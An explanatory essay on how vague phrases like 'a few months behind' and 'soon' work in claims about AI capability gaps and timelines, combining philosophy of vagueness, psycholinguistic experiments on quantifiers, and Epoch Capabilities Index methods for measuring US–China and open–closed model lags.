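# Vague language in claims about AI capability gaps and timelines

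## What makes a claim about an AI gap or date vague

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are often expressed as a distance in time. A journalist writes that one company is "a few months behind" another, an official calls a model "near-frontier" (the frontier being the most capable AI models at a given date), and an executive expects human-level AI "soon". These claims are informative, but readers can interpret them differently, and it is often hard to say what observation would prove one false. Philosophers and linguists have long studied this kind of unclarity, mostly using examples such as heaps of sand and baldness, and their distinctions apply fairly easily to AI.

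DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it "about 8 months" behind. These claims could both be correct, because each leaves some things unspecified. A claim can do this in several ways.

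### Vagueness and the sorites argument

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no agreed cut-off. "A few" is vague because nothing in English settles whether five counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* traces this account to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1902 that the uncertainty in such cases comes from the speaker's unsettled "habits of language" and would remain even if the listener knew everything.

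Many doubtful cases look like vagueness when the evidence is only incomplete. Suppose a lab has tried its new model on twenty tasks and cannot tell whether it trails a rival by two months or by seven. More testing will help. Now suppose the lab tests thoroughly and finds that the lag is 152 days, or five months. Further testing cannot settle whether 152 days is "a few months", because the phrase itself is vague.

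The classic way to bring this out is the sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it needs a series of values in order, neighbouring values that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. Lags counted in days meet all of these conditions:

- A lag of 90 days is a lag of a few months.
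- If a lag of *n* days is a lag of a few months, so is a lag of *n* + 1 days.
- Therefore a lag of 1,095 days, or three years, is a lag of a few months.

Reaching that conclusion takes 1,005 applications of the middle premise. The argument also works downwards, so after 90 steps a rival that releases an equal model on the same day is "a few months behind". The middle premise seems to be the false one, but rejecting it has an unwelcome consequence. In ordinary logic, there must then be some exact day, perhaps the 140th, on which a lag is still "a few months", and one day later it no longer is.

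Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that a vague word has an exact boundary but that nobody can know where it lies. Others, called supervaluationists, count a sentence as true only if it holds on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise. On their view, it is true that there is a last day the word applies to, but it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. A reader of AI news does not have to choose between these theories, because the reader cannot look up the boundary on either one.

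### Ambiguity, underspecification, generality and uncertainty

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Behind," for example, can refer to the time since the frontier had the trailing model's present ability, or to the time until the trailing developer reaches today's frontier. A speaker asked which she meant can choose the first, because the word already has that meaning. "A few months" is vague, so a speaker asked how many days it covers can stipulate a number, but the phrase did not have that exact meaning until she did.

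Sources disagree on whether vagueness is separate from ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression has many precise meanings that are very close together. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats them as distinct kinds of interpretive uncertainty. The distinction is useful for claims about AI because a writer fixes an ambiguous word by choosing one of its existing meanings, and a vague word by giving a number.

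A claim is underspecified when it leaves out something readers need to check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. His words are clear, but the listener does not know which sister he means. "V4 Pro is 8 months behind the best US models" is underspecified in the same way if nobody names the test. The exact number makes the omission easy to miss.

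Generality is also different from vagueness, and mostly harmless. "Less than two years behind" covers lags of both 3 and 20 months, but its limit is exactly 24 months, so anyone who knows the test and the models can check it. A less detailed claim is also more likely to be right.

Uncertainty, the item on this list that people most often confuse with vagueness, means that the speaker does not know the value. The claim that a lag is "6 months, plus or minus 2" is uncertain but not vague, because the range ends exactly at 4 and 8 months, and a lag of 8.5 months lies outside it. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that the scientific form "193 ± 5 cm" gives a range with a certain probability and usually assumes a normal distribution around the middle value.

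A claim that the lag is 6 months, plus or minus 2, is uncertain but not vague. It is still underspecified if it doesn't state what the 2 means, which would take only a few words. If the 2 marks a 95 percent interval, the chance that the true lag exceeds 8 months is about 2.5 percent. If it marks one standard deviation, the chance is about 16 percent.

Both published figures for V4 Pro are general as well as vague. Without "approximately," DeepSeek's "3 to 6 months" would be general but have exact endpoints. CAISI's "about 8" is vague in the way Égré and colleagues describe for "around." If 10 months counts as about 8, it is hard to deny that 10 months and a day does too.

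### What a full claim must fix

A claim about a gap between AI developers needs at least the following before anyone can check it.

- Which models. "China" and "the US" are not models. CAISI compared the most capable publicly released models from each country, which leaves out whatever the labs hold back. "Frontier" needs a qualifier for the same reason. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it wrote of a "domestic frontier" and a "global open-weight model frontier", and a model can sit at either of these while trailing the best in the world.
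- Which capability. DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months concerned reasoning. In the same report the company had V4 Pro ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of handling very long inputs, so on that skill the lag would be negative.
- Which test. Usually this means a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. The claim should name it and say whether its tasks are public, since a model may have trained on public ones.
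- Which date. Most lags run between release dates, the days on which developers made their models available. Even that can be unclear. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists two release dates for V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 for the preview and 13 August for the official version. They are 111 days apart, so if the two versions performed alike, the choice of date alone would move the lag by more than three and a half months.
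- Which direction in time, backward or forward.
- What margin of error. CAISI gave 95 percent intervals for the models' capability scores. For the lag in months it gave only the word "about".

CAISI's claim meets most of the criteria on this list. A news headline has less room for detail. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) ran in late November under a headline with the words "by up to nine months versus competitors". "May" gives no probability, "up to" gives a maximum but no minimum, and the headline names no model, test or date. A lag of zero, four or nine months would fit it.

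Claims about when something will happen need a different list, and a shorter one.

- Which event. "Human-level AI" could mean a system that passes a set of exams or one that can do every office job, and those may arrive years apart.
- Which probability. "AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2030" might express near-certainty or a one-in-five chance.
- Which date. A probability with no deadline can never turn out wrong, because the event may always come later.
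- Who judges. Two people can look at the same system on the same day and disagree about whether it counts. Someone has to have the last word, preferably under rules that the forecaster wrote down beforehand.

An invented example of a precise claim is: "There is a 30 percent chance that before 1 January 2030 a publicly released model will score at least 90 percent on benchmark B, according to the organisation that runs B." This is narrower and less interesting than "human-level AI is coming soon". The benchmark score may also not be what the speaker cares about, and a more precise date would not fix that.

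### Who relies on these claims

The US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. People then cite estimates of the gap in arguments about export rules. Days after the V4 release, Council on Foreign Relations fellow Chris McGuire cited DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). He found it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead, and concluded that chip controls were working and that Washington should close their loopholes.

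Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported on 22 July that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had "seemingly" cut the US lead "from months to weeks". Chow's list of questions for Washington included how tightly to control access to the best US models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. An official who took "weeks" literally would be making these decisions for a very different situation from the one McGuire had described three months earlier.

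Companies that buy AI also use gap claims, because a cheaper model that is slightly behind may be good enough. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, argued that "second-best models carry enormous competitive value" when they are cheap and open. Labs also track how close their rivals are, since a lab that believes its nearest competitor is a few weeks away has less room to delay a model for further safety tests than one that believes it has a year.

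### When vagueness does no harm

Égré and colleagues argue that a vague word can be the best choice for an honest speaker who does not know the exact answer. They imagine someone who is asked how many people came to a party. She is sure the number was between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely, and is 80 percent confident that it was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out which values she thinks are most likely. "Between 60 and 80" may turn out to be false. "Around 70" rules nothing out and still conveys which values she thinks are most likely.

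A small calculation similar to their model shows how much a word like "about" can convey. Suppose a listener initially thinks every lag from 0 to 16 whole months is equally likely. She takes "about 8" to mean "within *i* months of 8" and, not knowing *i*, treats every value of *i* from 0 to 8 as equally likely. A lag of *k* months then fits 9 − |*k* − 8| of the nine possible widths, so its probability is that number divided by 81, the total over all lags. Hearing "about 8" raises the probability that the lag is within two months of 8 from 5/17 (29 percent) to 39/81 (48 percent). A lag of 16 months is still possible, with a probability of about 1 percent.

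The argument for vague wording is strongest for conversation. Égré and colleagues point out that the speaker could also state her confidence outright, but they object that such a sentence is complex to put together. That difficulty matters in casual conversation, but in a government evaluation with an appendix, stating confidence takes only one more line.

Others doubt that vagueness itself is what makes vague language useful. Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, examined nine arguments for the value of vagueness and found none conclusive. One comes from van Deemter, in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*. An emperor who is told that a thief is "tall" can save time by searching his thousand servants from the tallest down. Lanius replies that the ranking saves the time, and that "tall" with an exact cut-off would rank the servants just as well. Experimental evidence for the benefits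 is also thin. *The elusive benefits of vagueness* reviews controlled studies that tried to separate vagueness from features that tend to accompany it, and reports that the benefits for readers are "proving to be elusive".

Lanius does accept a weaker point from the logician Rohit Parikh, that vague messages work as long as they do not seriously obstruct the purpose of the conversation. This suggests that a vague claim about AI does harm when someone faces a decision that would come out differently under two readings the words allow, and real readers hold both readings.

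Suppose a company can rent a closed model for $20,000 a month or sign a one-year contract for $100,000, and plans to switch as soon as an open-weight model matches the closed one. It hears that open-weight models are "a few months" from doing so. If that means three or four months, renting costs $60,000 or $80,000, so renting is cheaper either way and the vagueness doesn't affect the decision. If it means six months, renting costs $120,000 and the company should have signed the contract.

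Export policy is less clear-cut. McGuire thought the US lead was holding and wanted the loopholes in chip controls closed. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic, a US lab, said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap and also asked for tighter controls. If a steady gap and a shrinking one lead to the same advice, a more exact figure for the gap would probably not have changed that advice, though it might change how much a government is willing to give up to follow it.

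## How people read "a few", "several" and "a couple"

The company choosing between a monthly rental and a one-year contract needed to know whether "a few months" meant three months or six. Psychologists and linguists have run many experiments on vague quantifiers, which are words for an inexact quantity, such as "a few", "several" or "many". Most of these experiments were about everyday objects and hardly any were about time, so applying their results to gaps between AI models takes some guesswork.

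### The numbers people give

In *A few or several?*, Katzir and Ariel (2023) showed 93 native speakers of American English complaints from product reviews, such as one about a laptop that arrived with "a few" or "several" dents. Participants judged how satisfied each customer was, then typed how many dents, missing pages or useless buttons they thought there were. The average was 3.71 for "a few" (standard deviation 1.95) and 5.47 for "several" (standard deviation 3.46). So 2 and 5 were both ordinary readings of "a few", and people disagreed even more about "several".

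If people interpret these words for months as they do for dents, the choice of word could determine whether a reader should rent at $20,000 a month or sign a $100,000 contract. The average reader of "a few months" would expect to rent for 3.71 months, at about $74,000, and should rent. The average reader of "several months" would expect 5.47 months, at about $109,000, and should sign the contract. CAISI's figure of about 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than two standard deviations above the average reading of "a few", but less than one above the average for "several". Reporting it as "a few months" would probably give most readers too small a number.

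The best evidence on "a couple" comes from Pogue (2013), *What makes a few more than a lot*. Pogue showed 78 native English speakers, recruited online, a sentence with an exact number, such as one saying that a man had 10 Facebook friends. They then saw the same sentence with a vague expression in place of the number and rated how acceptable it was as a description, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). The table gives some of the average ratings.

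| Expression | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a couple", smartphones | 4.82 | 3.24 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
| "a couple", Facebook friends | 4.84 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| "a few", smartphones | 3.31 | 4.38 | 3.85 | 2.28 |
| "a few", Facebook friends | 3.67 | 4.44 | 4.56 | 3.74 |

"A couple" comes close to meaning exactly two. People were roughly neutral about using it for three and mostly disliked it for larger numbers. "A few" suits both three and five, whatever the objects are, but at ten it depends on the objects. People accepted "a few" for ten Facebook friends and rejected it for ten smartphones.

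Larger samples show no sign of a shared cut-off either. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 English speakers, who judged how accurately statements with words like "a few" and "many" described photographs of between 2 and 100 objects. The average rating for "a few" fell gradually as the number of objects rose. This could happen even if each person had a sharp cut-off, as long as the cut-offs differed from person to person.

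### Why "several" makes a stronger case

Participants in Katzir and Ariel's experiment also rated customers who complained of "several" faults as less satisfied than those who complained of "a few". The average ratings were 18.9 and 30.8, on a scale where higher meant happier. Part of the difference arose because people took "several" to mean more faults, but about 10 of the 12 points remained when Katzir and Ariel statistically controlled for the number each participant had typed. They concluded that "several" supports the speaker's argument more strongly than "a few" does, beyond the effect of the larger quantity.

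A follow-up with 480 people tested this another way. Each person rated the coherence of one short exchange. In it, one speaker says that a woman has "a few" problems, and another answers either "No, she has several" or "Yes, she has several". When the exchange used "four" and "six" instead, people found "no" coherent (6.23 out of 7) and "yes" incoherent (2.01), as expected of two different numbers. With "a few" and "several", they accepted both answers (5.32 for "no" and 5.78 for "yes"). People evidently do not treat the two expressions as simply a smaller and a larger number.

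Katzir and Ariel then looked at how Americans use the words in a large collection of texts. "Only" and "just" appeared with "a few" about 16,500 times and with "several" 138 times. "Several" was also more common in newspapers and academic writing, where writers are often trying to persuade.

"Only a few months behind" is natural English, but "only several months behind" is not. A writer who wants the race to sound close will choose "a few", and one who wants the American lead to sound comfortable does better with "several", even if both have the same lag in mind. Katzir and Ariel tested complaints about products, not claims about time, so this is a guess, but the pattern in their text counts fits it.

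### The cut-off depends on what the reader expected

Pogue's surveys also asked people what number they would understand by "a few" in different situations. The average answer was about 4 for trips to the mall in a semester, 8 for e-mails in a week and 76 for Facebook friends. People can take "a few" to mean more than three to five even when three to five would be plausible. When Pogue asked 44 people how plausible three to five would be, they rated it 4.42 out of 5 for e-mails in a week, where the average reading was about eight. This counts against the explanation that "a few" always means three to five and that readers choose a higher number only when three to five would be absurd.

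Pogue's other explanation was that the size of "a few" depends on what is normal in the situation. To test it, Pogue told 32 people about invented objects that villagers collect, so that nobody had prior knowledge of them. Three owners each had the same number, either small (3 or 5) or large (30 or 40). A fourth owner had "a few". Participants could pick one of two cards showing numbers, or a face-down card if they thought neither was right. When the others owned 30 or 40, 66 percent picked the smaller of the two visible numbers, which was 5 or 10. When the others owned 3 or 5, only 22 percent did. Pogue notes a weakness in the design. Because the three owners had identical collections, participants may have thought a very different number was impossible.

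People's sense of what is normal also varies with their own habits. Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1994), in *How much is ‘quite a bit’?*, ran two split-ballot experiments, in which different respondents get different versions of a question, inside national surveys of 1,028 and 1,106 people. In the first, people's estimates of how much television others watched varied with how much they watched themselves and with the behaviour of their social group. The second extended the result to phrases like "quite a bit". Wright and colleagues proposed that people interpret such phrases by working out how most people behave. Two respondents who choose the same phrase may therefore mean different numbers of hours.

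Linguists have a formal account of how "few" and "many" depend on expectations. Herbert Clark suggested it in 1991, Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp formalised it in 1996, and *Semantic values as latent parameters* (Schöller and Franke, 2015) tested it. The account has three steps.

1. The reader starts with an expectation, which gives a probability to every number that might turn up.
2. Adding these probabilities from zero upwards produces a running total, P(N ≤ *n*), the chance that the number is *n* or lower.
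3. Each word has a fixed threshold on that running total. "Many" applies from the smallest *n* at which the total is above the threshold for "many". "Few" applies up to the largest *n* at which the total is still below the threshold for "few".

The thresholds are part of what the words mean, so they stay the same across situations, but the cut-off number changes with what people expect. In Schöller and Franke's illustration, "many burgers" begins at about 27 for a man expected to eat about 20 burgers a month, and at about 12 for a man expected to eat fewer.

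Lags between AI models work the same way. Suppose an official thinks the lag is equally likely to be any whole number of months from 18 to 30, and an engineer thinks it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 4. Let the threshold for "few" be 25 percent, roughly where Clark put it, and the threshold for "many" be 75 percent.

| | Official (expects 18 to 30 months) | Engineer (expects 0 to 4 months) |
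|---|---|---|
| Probability of each value | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| "Few months" | up to 20, where the total is 3/13 (23%) | only 0, where the total is 1/5 (20%) |
| "Many months" | 27 or more, where the total reaches 10/13 (77%) | 3 or more, where the total reaches 4/5 (80%) |

The official would call a lag of 8 months "few months" and the engineer would call it "many months", although both use the words by the same rule. Calling 20 months "few months" sounds odd, probably because English has better phrases for it, such as "under two years". Schöller and Franke acknowledge that their model leaves out the other expressions a speaker could have chosen.

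They tested the account on 15 everyday topics, such as burgers, shoes and hours of television. To measure expectations, they had 80 people rate how likely different quantities were. Another 350 judged whether "few" or "many" described a given quantity well, and 60 picked the quantity they thought a speaker had in mind. If the account is right, one pair of thresholds should fit all 15 topics. For "many", 11 of the 15 were compatible with a threshold of about 75 percent. For "few", 13 were compatible with a threshold below 1 percent, much stricter than Clark's. That stricter threshold would lower the official's limit only from 20 months to 17, but for the engineer no lag would count as "few".

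Cigarettes were one of the topics that did not fit. Most people called any number above the lowest range on offer "many", whatever they expected a smoker to smoke. Schöller and Franke suspect that people were also judging how much anyone ought to smoke. Similarly, an official who thinks her country ought to be two years ahead in AI might call an 8-month lead small even if she had predicted it exactly.

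In a later experiment, reported in *How many manys?*, Schöller and Franke told 160 people stories such as one in which there were 12 muffins on a table and Ed ate "many" of them. People would expect Ed to eat a lot if he had arrived hungry, and not much if he had arrived full. Across all the stories, people took "many" to mean 73 percent of the total when they expected a lot and 58 percent when they did not, or about 9 muffins against 7. Schöller and Franke estimated a threshold for "many" of 69 percent for plain counts and 83 percent for shares of a known total. A separate threshold for each topic fitted the data somewhat better than a single one, but they were reluctant to give up the single threshold because a child could hardly learn a new meaning of "many" for every topic.

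All of this concerns "few", not "a few". Wong and colleagues review earlier research which found that "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. Similarly, "few months separate the two labs" plays down the gap, while "a few months separate the two labs" only states that there is one. Pogue's evidence suggests that expectations also change how people read "a few". It is less detailed than Schöller and Franke's evidence, but it concerns "a few" itself.

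### When a vague answer is as accurate as a number

*Numeric Estimation and Response Options* (Al Baghal, 2014) complicates the case against vague words. In its experiment, 124 students watched a long list of word pairs, such as CITY with Miami, in which some words appeared 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 times. The students then reported how often each word had appeared, including some that never had. Sixty-three answered with a number. The other 61 chose from six phrases running from "never" to "very often", and afterwards wrote down what number each phrase had meant to them.

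After Al Baghal converted the phrases into numbers, they were about as accurate as the numbers people gave directly. The average error was 3.6 to 3.8 appearances for people who used phrases and 3.9 to 4.0 for people who gave numbers. For words that came up only twice, the phrases were more accurate, with an error of about 2.0 against 2.4 to 3.1. For words that came up 12 or 16 times, the numbers were slightly more accurate. Al Baghal attributes this to people often remembering quantities as a rough impression, so that turning the impression into an exact figure adds error. An analyst with only a rough sense that a lab is behind might likewise lose accuracy by turning it into a number.

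The result depends on the conversion, however. Al Baghal used each person's own translation, and these varied widely. "Very often" meant 7 times to one student and 37 to another. A newspaper reader who sees "a few months" has no such translation from the writer. There were also six phrases for six true frequencies, which may have made the task easier for the students who used the phrases. Al Baghal advises against vague words where the actual count matters, as with the number of times someone has been in hospital. The exact length of a lag matters in the same way when it feeds into an export rule or a purchase.

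### Phrases about time

There is much less research on vague phrases for durations, but its findings are similar. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models how people use "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". It uses ratings from 100 native English speakers for each of six events, from brushing one's teeth to getting married. A typical item gave the time since Tom's birthday and asked how well "recently" described it.

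They then fitted a model in which each phrase has a fixed meaning and each event stretches or shrinks the time scale. Their fitted values imply that the rating for "recently" falls to the middle of the scale about two hours after brushing one's teeth, a month after a birthday and seven or eight months after a wedding. Earlier researchers had argued that the stretching depends on how long an event lasts and how often it happens. If so, "a recently released model" should cover a shorter time when labs release models every few weeks than when they release one a year.

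The same phrase also means different things from different speakers. In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, Cao and Schuster asked 20 people what a man in an airport queue would say when a sign showed his waiting time. "For a bit" was most popular at 15 minutes and had almost disappeared by 45. Another 20 people judged what a woman lying down because she felt unwell would say, and for her the phrase stayed fairly popular up to an hour. Then 60 other people listened to the man in the queue. Half of them heard him call 30 minutes "a bit", and the other half heard him call it "a while". Afterwards each group expected him to keep using the phrase they had heard. By the same process, someone who has followed one analyst for years may know quite well what she means by "a few months", while someone who meets the phrase in a headline has no such experience to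 draw on.

None of these researchers tested "soon" or "a few months", and Kenneweg and colleagues remark that vague time phrases have had little attention. Applying the findings about dents or Facebook friends to months is therefore an inference. "A few" may cover a narrower range with months, because a person can have hundreds of friends, but periods longer than twelve months can be described in years. "A few months" can probably mean six or eight, but it is hard to imagine it meaning 20.

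### Months, quarters and weeks

The unit a writer chooses affects how people read even an exact duration. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that people take "12 months" or "365 days" as a more precise estimate than "1 year", and trust it more. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was being cooperative. Trusting a finer unit is often reasonable, because speakers tend to choose finer units when they are confident (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013).

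A lab that says its rival is "12 weeks" behind will sound more as if it has measured the gap than a lab that says "3 months" or "a quarter". The three lengths are almost the same, since 12 weeks is 84 days and three months is 89 to 92. If the lab chose weeks only for effect, readers will trust the figure more than they should. They may trust "a few months" too little, because a writer may choose that phrase out of habit even when she knows the number.

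It is harder to predict whether the change of unit makes a gap feel longer. Ulkumen and Thomas (2013) describe two opposing effects. A year may feel longer than 12 months because people use years for long periods, but 365 days may feel longer than 12 months because 365 is a bigger number. *Years, Months, and Days versus 1, 12, and 365* (2011) describes the same conflict for changes in delivery time. An increase from 7 to 21 days can seem larger than one from 1 to 3 weeks because the numbers are bigger, or smaller because a day is a smaller unit than a week.

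According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a period feels longer when it is given as a length of time than when it is given by its start date, as in "since 2016". So "8 months behind" might sound like a bigger gap than "level with the best models of August 2025", although they mean the same thing for a model released in April 2026.

### Two readers of "a few months behind"

Suppose the official and the engineer both read that a Chinese model is "a few months behind". The official expected a two-year gap and is surprised that it is so small, while the engineer expected no gap and is surprised that there is one. If people adjust "a few" to their expectations for months, as they did for Pogue's invented objects, the two will also interpret the phrase differently. The official may take it to mean six or eight months, and the engineer two or three.

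An evaluator then tests the model thoroughly and finds a lag of 8 months. The official thinks the article was about right, while the engineer thinks it understated the gap by more than half. They may then argue about whether the journalist was careless, although they differ only in what they believed before reading the article.

The strength of this effect for months is unknown, but it would be easy to measure. Researchers could give half of a sample a short background text describing a two-year gap between the leading labs, and the other half a text describing labs that are almost tied. Everyone would then read the same sentence about a model that is "a few months behind" and type how many months they think that means.

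## What "months behind" measures

An exact number of months might not have ended the argument between the official and the engineer, because "months behind" can mean several things. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Chinese models then trailed the best US ones and got answers from 1.2 to 11 months. The answers vary with the index, the method of deriving a date from it, and whether the months are counted backwards or forwards in time.

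### Looking back and looking forward

"Behind" can refer to either of two lags. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was where the trailing model is now, and the forward-looking lag is the time until the trailing developer reaches today's frontier. To write these as formulas, let *F*(*t*) be the highest score of any frontier model released by date *t*, and *T*(*t*) the highest score of any model from the trailing side released by then.

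- Backward-looking lag on date *t* = *t* − *u*, where *u* is the last date on which *F*(*u*) ≤ *T*(*t*).
- Forward-looking lag on date *t* = *v* − *t*, where *v* is the first date on which *T*(*v*) ≥ *F*(*t*).

Anyone with a list of scores and release dates can calculate the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag depends on a future date, so it is a forecast. According to scaling01, this is why people usually mean the backward-looking one.

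The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the scores rise in straight lines, the frontier by *f* points a year and the trailing side by *r*, and are now *d* points apart. The backward-looking lag is *d*/*f* years and the forward-looking lag is *d*/*r* years. If the gap is 7 points and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6 months. The forward-looking lag is 8.4 months if the trailing side gains 10 points a year, and 3 months if it gains 28.

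"Catching up" often means drawing level with a frontier that keeps moving, which takes a different length of time, *d*/(*r* − *f*). In the example, it takes 6 months if the follower gains 28 points a year, and it never happens if the follower gains 14 or fewer. Readers of the headline above Ahmed's article cannot tell which of these quantities "up to nine months" refers to.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

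These formulas need a score that can compare models of very different ability. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100 percent. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks. To address both problems, the research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability fitted to many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method.

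The method rests on item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. IRT infers the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, from the record of who solved what. Its central formula is:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the test-taker's capability, *D* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which sets how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When *C* equals *D*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^*a*. The ECI formula leaves out the parameter for lucky guesses that the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook includes.

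Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so the left-hand side becomes the score a model is expected to get. Its example is two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
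| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same lead in points can therefore look small or large depending on the benchmark. If the trailing model scores 50 percent on both benchmarks, a model 8 points ahead should score about 65 percent on WeirdML and 84 percent on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, which is possible because some models have been tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model X, with a capability of 130, scored 50 percent on the easy one and 10 percent on the hard one. The easy benchmark therefore has a difficulty of 130. The natural logarithm of 0.1/0.9 is −2.2, and dividing by the slope gives −22, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 22 points above X's capability, at 152. Model Y was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent, so its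 capability is 152. Model Z was tested only on the easy one and scored 73 percent, so its capability is 140. Y and Z have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through X's results, which put Y 12 points ahead.

Real scores are noisy and never fit the formula exactly. Epoch AI uses a Bayesian model, which gives each capability a range of plausible values, and publishes the average with a 90 percent interval. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that switching to this model gave the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

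Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is 15 points above GPT-5, not "10 percent better". The fit doesn't use dates, so expressing a gap in months requires looking up when the models were released.

Two weaknesses of the ECI affect every lag calculated from it. The index combines all abilities into one number, so a model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere may get a low score. Epoch AI also refits the whole scale as new results arrive, which changes old scores. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63, enough to make it the highest-scoring model when it was released in February. In the data from 1 September, it scored 154.61 and had never held the top score.

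An independent check is fairly reassuring about the ranking. *Messier* (2026), a study built on a large collection of test results for AI agents, fitted a simpler version of IRT to its own mix of benchmarks. For the 74 models that also had an ECI score, the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the order of the models more than the distances between them, which the study did not compare. A lag estimated from neighbouring models in the ranking depends mainly on the order, while one read off a trend line also depends on the distances.

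### The gap between the US and China, day by day

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate how far Chinese models had trailed US ones since 2023.

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out. Drop the first on each list, since it was probably not at the true frontier.
2. For a given day, take the best Chinese score.
3. Find when the US leader was last no more than one point above that score. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal.
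4. The lag is the time from then to the given day.
5. Repeat for every day on which both countries have a score, and average.

The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

The third step can be read in two ways, because scores jump from one release to the next. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with a score between those of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1. The lag is about four months if counted from the release of o1-preview, 130 days earlier, or about one month if counted from when o1 passed R1's score, 34 days earlier. Epoch AI's wording suggests the shorter count, but its published minimum of four months fits the longer one.

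Alibaba's Qwen3 shows how the lag then changes. The July 2025 version scored 145.26. OpenAI's o3 was 1.5 points higher, so the most recent record-setting US model no more than a point above Qwen3 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March (144.03). When Qwen3 came out on 25 July, the lag on the longer count was 122 days, or 4 months. Over the following months Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new models, but none came within a point of o3. The best Chinese model was therefore still matched to 25 March, and the lag grew by a day each day, reaching 281 days, or just over 9 months, by 31 December.

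A release by the leader does not affect the backward-looking lag. If a US lab had doubled its score in September 2025, the Chinese lag would have been one day longer the next day, as on any other day. The lag falls only when the trailing side releases something better.

A developer's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until the next release, so its release-day lag is smaller than its average lag. If a developer releases a model every six months, each time matching a US model that is four months old, its lag climbs from 4 months to 10 and averages 7. A journalist writing on launch day could truthfully say the developer is 4 months behind, and a think tank could truthfully say 7. Most coverage comes on launch days, so the smaller figure probably gets more attention.

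### From points to months

In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed models, which developers offer only through their own services. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the open-weight models lagged by an average of 4 months and by an average of 8 ECI points. Both figures describe the same models over the same period, so it should be possible to convert one into the other.

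Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the best score rises. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a gain of eight points takes 8/14 of a year, or nearly 7 months.

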